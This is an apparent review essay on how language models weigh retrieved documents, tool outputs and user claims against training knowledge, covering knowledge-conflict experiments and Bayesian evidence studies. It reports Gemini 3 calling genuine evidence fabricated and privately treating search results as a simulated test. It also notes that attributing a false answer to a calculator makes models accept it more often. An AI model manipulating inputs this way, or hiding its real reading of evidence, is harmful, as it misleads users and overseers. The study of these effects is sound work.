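Whether the first premise holds depends on what counts as a sense. A text-only model already has one if any channel for outside input qualifies, but even a camera may not provide one if a sense requires rich experience. Chalmers notes that an image file and its transcription into text are both strings of numbers, and that a powerful model might process them almost equally well, so it is hard to see why one should count as perception and the other as reading.

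In *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad (2024) stands by the charge of parasitism that Floridi and colleagues adopted. Harnad's old example was a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more definitions. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) makes the related point that models without sensors infer the content of their words from neighbouring words and never perceive it.

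The usual answer is that the words have causes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) points out that a model learns about cats from text, but cats caused the text. A causal link alone would be too weak a test, since some causal chain connects almost everything to almost everything else. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) sets a stricter one. In a later post on the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. It must carry information about the thing, perhaps indirectly, and training must have preserved the state *because* carrying that information helped. They argue that further training for factual accuracy can satisfy the second condition. On the first, they note that people know about quarks and ancient cities only through books, instruments and other people, though they grant that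 models depend on such intermediaries for everything.

In a comment below the post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more elaborate causal chains don't change this. This may be a fair objection to a theory of meaning, but people can still use a thermometer to learn the temperature, because the correlation is enough for that. Chalmers's argument removes one reason to think that a model *could not* learn about the world from messages, but it doesn't show that any existing model does this well, or that language models think at all.

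In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) give interaction a larger role. They argue that symbols gain meaning from a consistent environment outside the symbols, which can be digital. They imagine an agent on the internet that has to earn a sum of money by a deadline. It sells small programs, compares the income from each method and drops the ones that fail. This is a good example because the agent can't put money in its account by predicting that it will be there. But Ma and Narayanan say that tools generally ground a model, and the outputs of some tools depend much less on the world than a bank balance does.

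### Observers, computations and generators

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, base their whole argument on that difference. They accept that a sensor can give a model new information, but they object to agent software that records whatever a tool returns as an observation, even when the tool is another language model. They argue that how a statement reached the agent is not a reason to believe it.

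They define the *warrant* of a proposition P as a pair, ⟨O, I⟩, where O is the set of observations that support P and I is the set of inference rules that lead from those observations to P. A step in a system's work strengthens the warrant only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. *Semantic laundering* occurs when a weakly warranted proposition crosses a boundary, such as a tool call, and the system then treats it as strongly warranted, although no step added an observation or a validated rule. The proposition may even be true, but the system is still wrong to treat it as strongly warranted.

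They then sort tools into three classes. *Observers*, such as database queries and sensors, return some state of the outside world. *Computations*, such as sorting and filtering, transform existing observations deterministically. *Generators*, such as language models, produce new propositions. Only the results of observers and computations may count as observations.

Their main result, the theorem of inevitable self-licensing, concerns systems that ignore these classes. It has three assumptions:

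1. The system treats the agent's statements and the tools' statements as the same type of thing, and as interchangeable.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. It gives each proposition a status, which may be to assert it, to assert it conditionally or to refuse, and statements written by a model may influence that choice.

In the proof sketch, a language-model agent in such a system generates a proposition p₁, and a tool passes it to a second language model, which returns p₂. Under the second assumption, p₂ is an observation, and under the third, it can influence the status of p₁. But p₂ is the same type of proposition as p₁, and the same kind of process produced both. The system has therefore used model output to certify model output, which Romanchuk and Bondar call circular justification. They conclude that no system satisfying all three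 assumptions can rule this out, and that a better second model would not help.

Their worked example is a few dozen lines of code. An agent running on GPT-5 mini has one tool, "risk_expert", which is described as assessing a task's risk. The tool only sends the task description to GPT-5.2 and asks for an assessment. The surrounding software adds the reply to the context as a tool result, and the agent uses it to suggest an action. No one examines the task at any point. An investigator tracing the basis for the recommendation would reach the expert tool and find only patterns in a model's weights behind it. In a medical variant, a tool returns "pneumonia" as a hypothesis with a confidence of 0.65, the system stores it as an observation, and it may then state the diagnosis without qualification.

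As a remedy, they propose labeling every tool with its class and keeping generator output out of the set of observations. The agent may still read what the second model wrote but may not count it as an observation.

### How well the classes hold up

Much of the theorem's conclusion is already in its assumptions. If a system files model output as observation and uses observations to decide what it asserts, then model output will help decide what it asserts. Romanchuk and Bondar more or less agree. They describe the result as a consequence of its premises that needs no experiment, and they say it does not apply to systems that label their tools. The theorem is still useful because it makes explicit a choice that the builders of such systems may not know they have made.

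The word "circular" is harder to defend. Two trial witnesses both produce sentences by the same kind of process, yet a court does not reason in a circle when it listens to the second. As with the two reporters at the bridge, whether the second adds independent evidence depends on whether they could have disagreed with the first. Two language models may be closer to one witness speaking twice, because they learned from overlapping text, but how close has to be measured and can't be inferred from the fact that both are language models.

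Gutiérrez's model of reviewers makes the difference concrete. Let α be the share of a model's claims that are wrong, c the share of those errors that fall in a blind spot common to all the reviewers, and s the chance that a reviewer catches any other error. If the reviewers work independently outside the blind spot, and every error they catch is fixed without creating another, the share still wrong after m reviewers is

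α[c + (1 − c)(1 − s)ᵐ]

Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time, and reviewers from a similar model share 60% of its errors and catch half of the rest. One reviewer reduces the errors to 16%. If it raises no false alarms, its approval raises the odds that a claim is right from 4:1 to 5:1, which is weak evidence, but still evidence. Adding more reviewers of the same kind can never reduce the errors below 12%. A single check that shares only 10% of the errors, and also catches half of the rest, reduces them to 11%. So Romanchuk and Bondar are right that adding similar models is a poor substitute for a different source. Their stricter rule, that a second model adds no warrant at all, holds only when the models share all their errors (c = 1). Their own sample code applies a less strict rule and grades a generator's output as "weak".

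A generator can also pass on a real observation. If the risk expert had access to the accident log for similar tasks, its verdict would depend on facts the agent had never seen. By the data processing inequality, the verdict could contain less information than the log, and the expert might garble it, but an agent that ignored the verdict would still lose evidence about accidents.

The observer class has the opposite problem. A web search queries an index, much as a database query does, so it seems to be an observer. But it observes only that a certain page exists and contains certain words. Those words may be false, and a language model may have written them. In the case of the microscopic bees, Google's AI Overview had correctly observed a web page in this sense. Databases have the same problem. If a company has a model fill in the "risk" column of its customer records overnight, an agent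 that queries the column in the morning gets generated text from an observer, and the laundering has happened one step earlier.

Whether a computation is trustworthy depends on whether its inputs were observations and whether someone has established that its procedure is correct. An average of five guesses, for example, is still a guess, even if the arithmetic is right. Determinism is not enough, since a language model that always picks its most probable token is also deterministic in principle.

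These cases suggest attaching the label to each item, with its history, instead of to the tool that delivered it. That would fit Romanchuk and Bondar's own principle that warrant should come from content and not from the channel, because a tool's class is a fact about the channel. It would also take much more work. Liu and colleagues warn that when one agent hands its findings to another, a summary may leave out where they came from, and later reasoning cannot recover that information. Labeling the tool is crude but takes little work, and it would have flagged the risk expert.

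### The questions on which the views part

The three views now differ on matters that experiments can decide:

- **How far does a document move a model that already has an answer?** The answer should hardly change if inputs are only more of the same signal, and should respond to agreement and contradiction alike if they work as evidence.
- **Does a model judge a source by whether the source agrees with it?** This is the difference between the two careless readers in the cold store. Random misreading weakens all evidence, whereas a reader who doubts only unwelcome reports can stay wrong through a long run of good ones.
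- **How often are sources wrong together, and wrong in the same places as the model?** Sorting inputs by origin is worth the trouble only if origins differ in this respect. If web pages shared no more errors with a model than thermometers do, the labels would be pointless.
- **Do images and sensor readings correct a model where text does not?** Their origin favours them, because nobody composed the reading. But a model that reports the usual scene in place of the actual one would waste that advantage.
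- **Does a program outside the model catch errors that a second model lets through?** Romanchuk and Bondar expect a difference in kind, and Gutiérrez's formula allows for one of degree, set by the size of the shared blind spot. Either way, a model usually has to write what the program checks, and an error made at that point could survive a perfect check.

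## What models do when a document contradicts what they learned in training

Researchers typically test whether outside text can overturn learned knowledge by first asking a model a question with nothing else in its context and recording the answer. They then add a passage containing a different answer, which creates a *knowledge conflict*, and ask again. They count how often the model gives the passage's answer, keeps its own, or gives neither.

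The passage in these experiments is usually false, because anyone can make a false one by changing a name. A model that follows it has therefore often given up a right answer for a wrong one, so a high score for following the document is not good in itself. The model's answer without the document also matters, since a model that never knew a fact has nothing to give up. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran the experiment on 31 open models. Some of the smaller ones could not name the author of any book in the test without help. They hardly ever contradicted a passage about a book's author, but this showed ignorance rather than openness to evidence.

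### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) set the usual form of the experiment in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Their software selected questions whose answers were people, places, organisations, dates or numbers, and replaced the answer throughout the accompanying passage with another of the same kind. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

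Researchers further trained T5, an early text model, to answer questions from a passage, then tested it on passages changed to give a different answer. They counted only questions that T5 got right with the original passage. T5 kept its old answer up to 20% of the time after training on a general set of questions, and up to 75% of the time after training on questions about news stories. Even the version trained on general questions seldom gave the new answer more than half the time, and many of its remaining answers matched neither passage. Larger versions of T5 kept their old answers more often than smaller ones.

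The altered passages had some effect even when the answer stayed the same. In 62% to 76% of those cases, depending on the question set, the general version of T5 was less confident than it had been with the original passage. Chance would give about half. After Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on passages with swapped names, it almost never gave its old answers. This suggests that the model had learned a habit in training, rather than that there was a limit on what it could take from a text.

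Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found nearly the opposite in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They used whole passages that argued fluently for the wrong answer. Models adopted that answer about 96% of the time when the passage was the only one in the context, but tended to keep their own answer when the context also included a passage supporting it.

### One sentence, a commitment and an instruction

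Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tries to reconcile these results by separating three situations that earlier studies had mixed. When a model reads one document and answers, how convincing the document is matters most. When the model has already stated its own answer and the document gives a different one, how well the model learned the fact in training matters most. In the third situation, the instructions specify which source to use.

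On this account, Longpre and Xie each gave models a single document, but the documents differed in quality. When software replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage, the rest of the text still fits Germany, and a model can notice the mismatch. A passage written to support the wrong answer has no such mismatch.

The figures behind this explanation need some correction. Jeripity Venkata says that Longpre's models ignored the document about 47% of the time, a single figure that hides a range of 20% to 75%. Jeripity Venkata also puts the gap between the studies at 49 percentage points, by subtracting the rate at which Longpre's models kept the learned answer (47%) from the rate at which Xie's models abandoned it (96%). Xie's models could have kept their learned answers at most 4% of the time, so the gap between the rates of keeping the learned answer is at least 43 points. Jeripity Venkata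 also attributes the finding about competing passages to another team and says it conflicts with Xie's, but the reference given for it has the catalogue number of Xie's own paper.

Jeripity Venkata did not test the explanation by varying the quality of the passages. Fouilhé and colleagues came closer by replacing a bare false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating the same claim. The probability of the false answer rose in all 31 models, by 1 to 57 points, with a median of 19. Coherence therefore matters, but its effect in a typical model is too small to explain a 43-point gap on its own.

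Some of the effect may not come from coherence. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, inserting an unrelated paragraph on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate of false answers from 29% to 93%. In other model families, such filler sometimes lowered the rate, by as much as 39 percentage points. Models have probably changed too, since Jeripity Venkata found that several recent ones accept a single false sentence with no supporting passage.

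That experiment used 450 questions, mostly about films and books. In one, the model read the false sentence "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" and was then asked who directed *Supercock*, an obscure film by Gus Trikonis. In another condition, the model answered first, and the next message said that a new source disagreed and gave the false sentence. In a smaller run of 100 questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

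| Model | False sentence alone | After committing, obscure facts | After committing, famous facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

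In Jeripity Venkata's detailed results, GPT-5.5's rate is 71.0% for famous facts and 94.6% for obscure ones. The discussion of safety mistakenly gives 94.6% as the rate for famous facts. A rate of 71.0% is still high for a false sentence with no named source and no argument, but it is far from the near-certainty the discussion suggests.

After committing to an answer, all five models resist contradiction more on famous facts than on obscure ones, although the difference is tiny for Gemini. This is roughly what a sensible reader would do, because a model has more reason to trust a fact it saw thousands of times in training. Some of the resistance was plainly justified, as when Llama rejected a sentence that said Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, was the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

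It is less clear that commitment itself causes the drop. The message saying that a new source disagrees also warns the model of a conflict, while the single-sentence condition has no such warning. Similarly, the instruction to use learned knowledge adds that the document may contain errors. Wording alone can have large effects. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed only the form of the question, for instance to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", one model's reliance on memory shifted by 95 points.

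Still, the last column shows that Claude and GPT-5.5 had not lost their learned answers. Given the same kind of false sentence, they gave the false answer every time when told to use only the document, and hardly ever when told to use their own knowledge. A count of answers therefore partly measures whether the model interpreted the question as being about what the document contains or about what is true. It isn't obvious which the user wants when a sentence about a film's director comes directly before a question about the film's director.

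### Documents against users

Users may also state an opinion of their own alongside a document. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics. Each question came in 13 versions. One had no assertion, four had a single right or wrong assertion from either a user or a document, and eight had an assertion from each, covering every combination of right and wrong in both orders.

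They then estimated how much each source changed the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, knowing the answer unaided multiplied the odds by about 70, a correct document by 10.5 and a correct user by 7.9. Documents had a larger effect than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. The preference for documents was modest on average and seems to come partly from the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and give useful replies. The Llama models favoured users before that training and documents after it.

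The test gave the models no reason to treat documents as more reliable than users, because the assertions came from the same templates and only the attribution changed. The preference for documents nearly disappeared when Li and colleagues used assertions tailored to the question, so a user whose claim closely fits the question can have about as much influence as a document. The models seem to rely on a source's label when they have little other information.

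Li and colleagues call a model "impressionable" if it accepts correct assertions at least half the time when its own answer is wrong, but keeps its own correct answer less than half the time when the assertion is wrong. Between 67% and 96% of the models were impressionable, depending on the question set and the source. In one comparison, models that were wrong accepted a correct document 90% of the time on average, while models that were right kept their answer against a wrong document only 31% of the time.

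These models took some account of whether an assertion was true, since they gave up about 69% of their right answers and 90% of their wrong ones. A model that took no account of truth would give up both equally often. A bare assertion also gives a model little to judge except how well it fits with what the model already knows.

Training can make a model change its answers less often but more selectively. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on examples with right, wrong and conflicting assertions. Afterwards it kept its correct answers against wrong assertions 67% of the time, up from 18%, but it accepted good corrections only 65% of the time, down from 92%. Before training, it gave up wrong answers at a rate about 10 points higher than right ones, and training widened that gap to 32 points.

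### When retrieval helps and when it harms

These experiments give models false statements, whereas search engines are meant to find true ones. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) tested that more ordinary case with 1,000 questions made from sentences in recent Wikipedia articles. A search program looked for the pages those articles cited. On questions that needed a single step of reasoning, GPT-5 got 39.4% right unaided and 83.5% with five retrieved documents. Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model, went from 7.7% to 73.5%.

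On questions whose evidence dated from 2025, GPT-5's score rose from 30.4% to 83.5%, although its training data ended in September 2024. This refutes the strong claim, much as a coin toss after training would. The model may well have learned some older background in training, but it could not have learned the new facts that way.

When the search missed at least one of the needed pages, GPT-5's correct answers fell from 82.7% to 55.4%, but its wrong answers rose only from 15.5% to 18.1%, because it declined to answer more often. After a failed search, models still correctly answered between 68% and 90% of the questions they could answer unaided, depending on the model.

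A failed search here meant only that a needed page was missing, so this result may not show that models resist bad documents. The pages the search did return might have been irrelevant, and some evidently contained the answer, since the models got 40% to 54% right even when both their unaided answer and the search had failed. Ignoring a distraction is easier than resisting a contradiction, but older models often failed to do even that. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which six models dropped their learned answer in over 60% of cases when the context held other text, whether or not it was relevant.

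Retrieving more text does not always help. When Do and colleagues gave two smaller models more documents per question, the models declined to answer less often, so they gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. The extra documents made the models more likely to answer even when those documents lacked the needed information.

*CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in medicine in which a model's learned knowledge and the external evidence disagreed in 19.2% of cases. The model was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the evidence in 52.6%. Always following the evidence would therefore give the right answer in only about one more case per hundred overall than always ignoring it. Picking the right side each time would gain another nine.

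Wang and colleagues built a system that produces separate answers from the model alone, a local medical library and a web search, then compares them. If the other two agree and the web answer contradicts them, the system accepts the web answer only if its evidence is credible, bears directly on the dispute and explains why the competing answer is less suitable. With Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model, the best versions of the system beat the strongest alternative methods by more than 11 points on two medical tests. Where the model already did well by itself, retrieving more information did not consistently help.

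Open contradictions are less common in some other fields. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a lecture on several years of research, Augenstein (2025) reports that they were rare among the pages her group retrieved to check factual claims, and that artificial tests had exaggerated how often models reject their context. If most retrieved pages either agree with the model or tell it something new, tests with planted falsehoods are a poor measure of its everyday accuracy. They still matter for security, because an attacker can plant a falsehood.

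Augenstein's group also found that facts that change over time, such as who holds an office, were harder to update from the context than facts that never change. Changing facts are also the ones for which people most need a search. The group suggests that the difficulty arises because training data contains several answers to such questions, so the model's knowledge already conflicts with itself. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but used mostly stable facts, for which frequent edits to a database entry seldom mean that the fact has changed.

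### Competing routes through the model

Each layer of a model runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Jin and colleagues, whose 2024 study Jeripity Venkata summarises, identified "context heads", which mainly carry information from the context towards the answer, and "memory heads", which mainly bring up learned knowledge. So although the same weights process everything, as proponents of the "same signal" view argue, the context and the learned knowledge can reach the answer through different heads.

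Fouilhé and colleagues looked for the layer at which either the learned answer or the one in the context becomes clearly more probable. They converted each layer's output directly into word probabilities, as if the model had stopped there, and compared the two answers. In every model family they tested, a clear gap appeared only in the second half of the layers.

These findings suggest that disabling the memory heads could help when a document is trustworthy, and disabling the context heads could help when it is not. However, a 2025 study that introduced ParaConflict, the question set Fouilhé and colleagues used, found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. A head that promotes the document's answer in one prompt may promote the learned answer in a similar one. Changing one head may therefore fail to steer a model reliably, and the effects of changing several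 do not simply add up.

Researchers also disagree about where the learned answer comes from. Sun and colleagues, in another study that Jeripity Venkata cites, traced some errors to attention heads that fail to retain the passage they attended to, and others to feed-forward modules, which process each token separately and can overwrite the context with learned knowledge. But Augenstein's group found that removing most of the neurons in these modules changed a model's predictions little, and suspects that attention also stores much of the knowledge. Both findings could be right if knowledge is stored in so many places that a model can lose many of them and still retain it.

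### Gemini 3 and the date

In the best-known recent case of a model rejecting good evidence, Google's Gemini 3 insisted that the year was 2024 when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested it on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. Its training data ended in 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google search results. Gemini 3 accused him of trying to trick it, called the material fabricated and listed supposed signs that AI had produced it, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025).

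Karpathy had forgotten to switch on Gemini 3's search tool. Once it was on, the model looked up the headlines, accepted that it was November 2025 and apologised for doubting the evidence.

The screenshots and the search tool could have shown Gemini 3 the same headlines. It makes some sense to give the search results more weight, because a user can forge a screenshot much more easily than the output of a search engine. But Gemini 3 went beyond treating the screenshots as unverified and claimed to find signs of forgery in genuine material. As the weak claim predicts, the model's expectation that the year was 2024 changed how it read the evidence against that date.

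The expectation was also poor, because people always use a model after its training data ends, often by a year or more. The model's best guess should have been a later date even without the articles.

Other users had the same problem. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one user describes showing the model a picture from a security camera and getting the reply that the year on it was wrong. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that when its writer asked Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI, the model's reasoning treated the newsletter as fiction and GPT-5 as an invented model. This happened even though the developer's instructions at the start of the context gave the correct date, so a trusted source was not enough to prevent the error.

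By February 2026, the problem had become harder to see. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, written by a user who worked with several models, describes Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning before it answered questions about current events. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth. But in its reasoning, it had noted that the search results dated from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, and had concluded that this suggested "alternate reality or satire".

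When asked about the vice president, the model wrote in its reasoning that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and considered whether the whole exchange was a test. It then decided to answer as if the results were real and current, with a disclaimer only if necessary. The user found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after spending a lot of time and text treating the present as hypothetical.

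In the standard experiment, these answers would count as cases of a model accepting a document over its learned knowledge. But in its reasoning, the model called the document fake and adopted its answer for the purposes of the conversation. A person who sees only a correct answer therefore can't tell that the model has rejected the source. This could matter when a task involves more than repeating a fact. For example, an agent that mistakes a real alarm for part of an exercise might report it accurately without acting on it.

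This evidence is limited because one user picked the examples. Written reasoning is also not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, so a line about simulated results may have had little effect. Nobody has measured how often models answer correctly from sources they dismiss in their reasoning.

Even so, the episode is a problem for each view of external inputs. The strong claim can't explain how switching on a search tool corrected the date. The weak claim fits the rejected screenshots well, but it doesn't fit the cases where models abandoned a film's real director after reading a single unsupported sentence. The correct answers in February support the view that inputs let the world correct the model, but a model that treats the news as fiction has taken in the information without accepting it as evidence. Sorting inputs by their origin is difficult because the model has to do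 the sorting too. Gemini 3's search results came from a sound source, but its reasoning still labeled them a simulation.

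## How far a model's own answer decides which outside answers it accepts

Most knowledge-conflict experiments record only which answer a model gives before and after it reads a document. This doesn't distinguish a model that was 51% sure of its answer from one that was 99.9% sure, although by Bayes' rule the first should need far less evidence to change its answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the probability a model assigned to each of several wrong answers, before and after showing it one of them as a calculator's result or a user's remark.

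The study ran more than ten million trials on twelve models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families, in eight domains that include arithmetic, word problems, electrical circuits, DNA sequences and family trees. All twelve have public weights, because the method needs exact probabilities for chosen answers and developers of closed models seldom provide these in full. The largest has 70 billion parameters, and none is among the strongest models now in use.

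### Three tasks from one question

One of the arithmetic problems is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. In the generation task, the model sees only the problem. In the checking task, it also sees a proposed answer, such as 137, and has to judge whether that answer is correct. In the use task, it has to solve the problem after receiving 137 from outside, either in a sentence from the user ("For reference, my calculator showed 137") or as the result of a calculator call it has just made.

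A model that answers 137 in the use task may be unable to do the sum, unable to recognise a wrong answer, or able to recognise one but failing to do so here. Measuring all three abilities on the same question helps to distinguish these explanations. In most trials, Kawada and Kellis told the model to give only its answer, without working, and switched off extended reasoning in the models that have it.

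The researchers sampled 48 unaided answers to each question. They used these to measure how often the model was right, which they call its competence on that question, and to find its most common wrong answer. They used half of the samples to select the questions and identify the common wrong answers, and the other half to take the measurements, so that chance results in the selection would not distort the analysis. Much of the analysis uses questions that the model got right between 10% and 90% of the time.

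Each arithmetic question also had a set of prepared wrong answers. For the question whose answer is 127, these included 128, 137, 138, 156 and 157. A model can rule out 138 by checking only the last digit, because 4 × 8 + 5 is 37 and the answer must therefore end in 7. Ruling out 137 takes the full calculation, because it also ends in 7.

### From the earlier odds to the final odds

Kawada and Kellis describe the effect of an outside answer with an equation for log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A log-odds of zero means that two answers are equally probable, and 2.3 means that one is about ten times as probable as the other. Let S be the log-odds of the suggested answer against the true one before the message, and M the log-odds afterwards. Then

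M = w × S + φ

Here w is the prior weight and φ is the message's push toward the suggested answer. The push depends on how the message reached the model, how hard the question is for the model, and whether the model checks the answer.

For a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, w is one and the push is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

M = S + log[P(message | suggested answer) / P(message | true answer)]

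A weight above one counts the model's first opinion more than once, and a weight below one discards part of it.

The Bayesian push is also smaller when the source often gives that answer by mistake. Suppose a calculator is right 99% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 1,000 wrong answers. When it shows 137, the likelihood ratio is 99 × 1,000 and the push is about 11.5. If half of its errors on this problem were 137, the ratio would be only 99 × 2 and the push about 5.3.

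The next table uses invented numbers. A message gives a push of 7 to a wrong answer. For simplicity, the only possible answers are the wrong one and the true one.

| Log-odds of the wrong answer before | Final log-odds with weight 0 | With weight 0.4 | With weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 (about 1 in 500 million) | 7 (99.9%) | −1 (27%) | −13 (about 2 in a million) |
| +2 (88%) | 7 (99.9%) | 7.8 (99.96%) | 9 (99.99%) |

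With a weight of one, the message has almost no practical effect on the wrong answer that the model found absurd. With a weight of 0.4, the same message gives that answer a better than one in four chance, because the model has discarded 12 of the 20 units of the truth's lead. The answer that the model already favoured wins in every column.

### Prior weights below one

Kawada and Kellis estimated the prior weight by showing a model different wrong answers to the same question in separate trials and comparing the log-odds before and after. The weight is the slope of the relation between the two. Comparing answers within one question keeps the question's difficulty constant.

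In arithmetic, the weights of the nine models tested ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. Every model had a lower weight when the answer came as a tool result (0.00 to 0.44) than when a user stated it (0.30 to 0.85). The table shows how often six of the models accepted two kinds of wrong answer. The first is the model's own most common error on the question. The second is a wrong number that the model never produced in its 48 samples, matched to the first for size of mistake and for whether the last digit is right.

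| Model | Weight, user statement | Weight, tool result | Accepts its usual error | Accepts a matched error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.61 | 0.42 | 65.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.60 | 0.00 | 93.9% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.11 | 94.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.44 | 99.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.11 | 98.5% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.33 | 97.1% | 66.3% |

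These results are evidence against the strong claim that external inputs are only more of the same signal. If inputs had no effect on a model, its weight would be one and its push would be zero. On a sample of 300 questions per model, the weights were far below one, and the typical push towards the suggested answer was between 7 and 36. The results are also evidence against the version of the weak claim in which a model gives its own opinion too much weight, since these models gave theirs too little.

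Experiments inside the network support the same conclusion. In Llama-3.1-8B, Kawada and Kellis blocked attention to the suggested number in a band of later layers. This lowered the log-probability of the model's usual error by 1.43, returning it close to its level before any suggestion. Blocking attention to randomly chosen words of the question changed it by 0.005. In another test, they kept a number in the same place in the text but attributed it to an unrelated problem, and the model's acceptance rate fell from 86% to 33%. The model was therefore responding to the number as a proposed answer, not merely copying any number it saw.

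A model can discount its own opinion without being open-minded in a useful way. After seeing a calculator's result, Gemma-4-E4B gave zero weight to its earlier preference between the suggested number and the truth. A wrong result would therefore mislead it as easily as a right one would correct it.

The exact figures deserve some caution because a Bayesian's slope would equal one only if the source's mistakes were unrelated to the model's own leanings. A model that expected a source to share its errors would reasonably give less credit to a suggestion it already found tempting, which would put its slope below one. This probably doesn't explain the results. A calculator is less likely than a person to make the mistakes that a model picked up from human writing, so the slope should be higher for calculators than for users, but it was lower.

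Measurement error could also pull the weights down. The probability score that Kawada and Kellis used for the starting point agreed only moderately with how often the models gave each answer when sampled, and noise in a starting measurement flattens a slope. They work out this bias for a different estimate, but the prior weights they report are uncorrected slopes. Noise can't easily explain the gap between tools and users, because both used the same starting scores. The weights also depend on the choice of questions. On the sample of 300 questions, Qwen3-32B's weight fell from 0.44 to 0.14 for users and from 0.33 to 0.04 for tools. All of these weights are below one, but their second decimal place means little.

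The weights also vary with the subject. Across 51 combinations of model and domain, they ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. For Llama-3.3-70B, the weight was 0.64 in arithmetic and 0.17 in logic puzzles. The difference between tools and users held in nine of twelve models on word problems, but it was small or reversed for several models in logic and physics. A single figure for how much a model relies on its tools would therefore be misleading.

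*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025), an earlier study, also found that language models only partly follow Bayesian theory. They respond to true evidence for a claim much as the theory says they should, but depart from it when given other kinds of evidence. Strong evidence could make the models highly confident without making them accurate. A model that gave little weight to its prior and was moved a lot by the evidence would show this pattern whenever the strong evidence was wrong.

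### Why shared errors get through

Gemma-4-31B was the hardest of the nine models to mislead with an unfamiliar number. It accepted matched errors 6.4% of the time and its own usual error 65.4% of the time, about ten times as often. Every model accepted its usual error more often than the matched ones. The difference was smallest in Qwen3-4B, which accepted almost any answer.

A source's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often it will mislead a model. Two calculators could each be wrong on 10% of questions, one making Gemma-4-31B's usual errors and the other making unrelated errors of the same size. At the measured rates, the model would accept a wrong answer from the first on about 6.5% of questions and from the second on about 0.6%. Tests that replace a tool's results with random wrong numbers can miss most of this danger.

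Giving the prior a low weight does not protect a model that already prefers a wrong answer. In that case S is positive in the equation, and multiplying it by 0.4 or 0.1 leaves it positive. If a source pushes in the same direction, the final log-odds are positive too, however heavily the model discounts its own answer. The only defence in the equation is a smaller push, and determining when to reduce the push requires some information about which mistakes the source tends to make.

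Before any message arrived, the models already gave the shared error a higher probability score than the correct answer on 77% to 96% of the relevant questions, depending on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shared error was the top choice on 48% of questions without a suggestion and on 98% with one. That model's 94% acceptance rate therefore includes many answers it would have given anyway. A source with the same mistakes confirmed those answers, when one with different mistakes might have corrected some of them.

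The prior scores do not explain the whole effect, because most models accepted their usual error somewhat more often than other wrong answers with similar scores. All nine models were also persuaded less often by "I believe the answer is 137" than by "my calculator showed 137", typically by about 18 percentage points, although both sentences came from the user and no calculator was present. Changing the name of the tool made little difference. Since a model sees only text, anyone who can write into its context can make an answer more persuasive by attributing it to an instrument.

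### When a wrong hint helps

A source can help one model and harm another even if its errors stay the same, because a more capable model gets more questions right unaided, and the source can change those answers to wrong ones. Kawada and Kellis tested this with near misses, wrong answers one higher than the correct answer. On questions models almost never solved unaided, a near miss raised the rate of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%. On questions they usually solved, similar hints lowered that rate from 76.3% to 22.4% in one case and from 100% to 40.8% in another.

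A wrong hint can help a weak solver. A number that is off by one still shows roughly where the answer lies, and the model may then find the correct answer. A stronger solver gains nothing from such a hint and may replace its own answer with the one it was shown.

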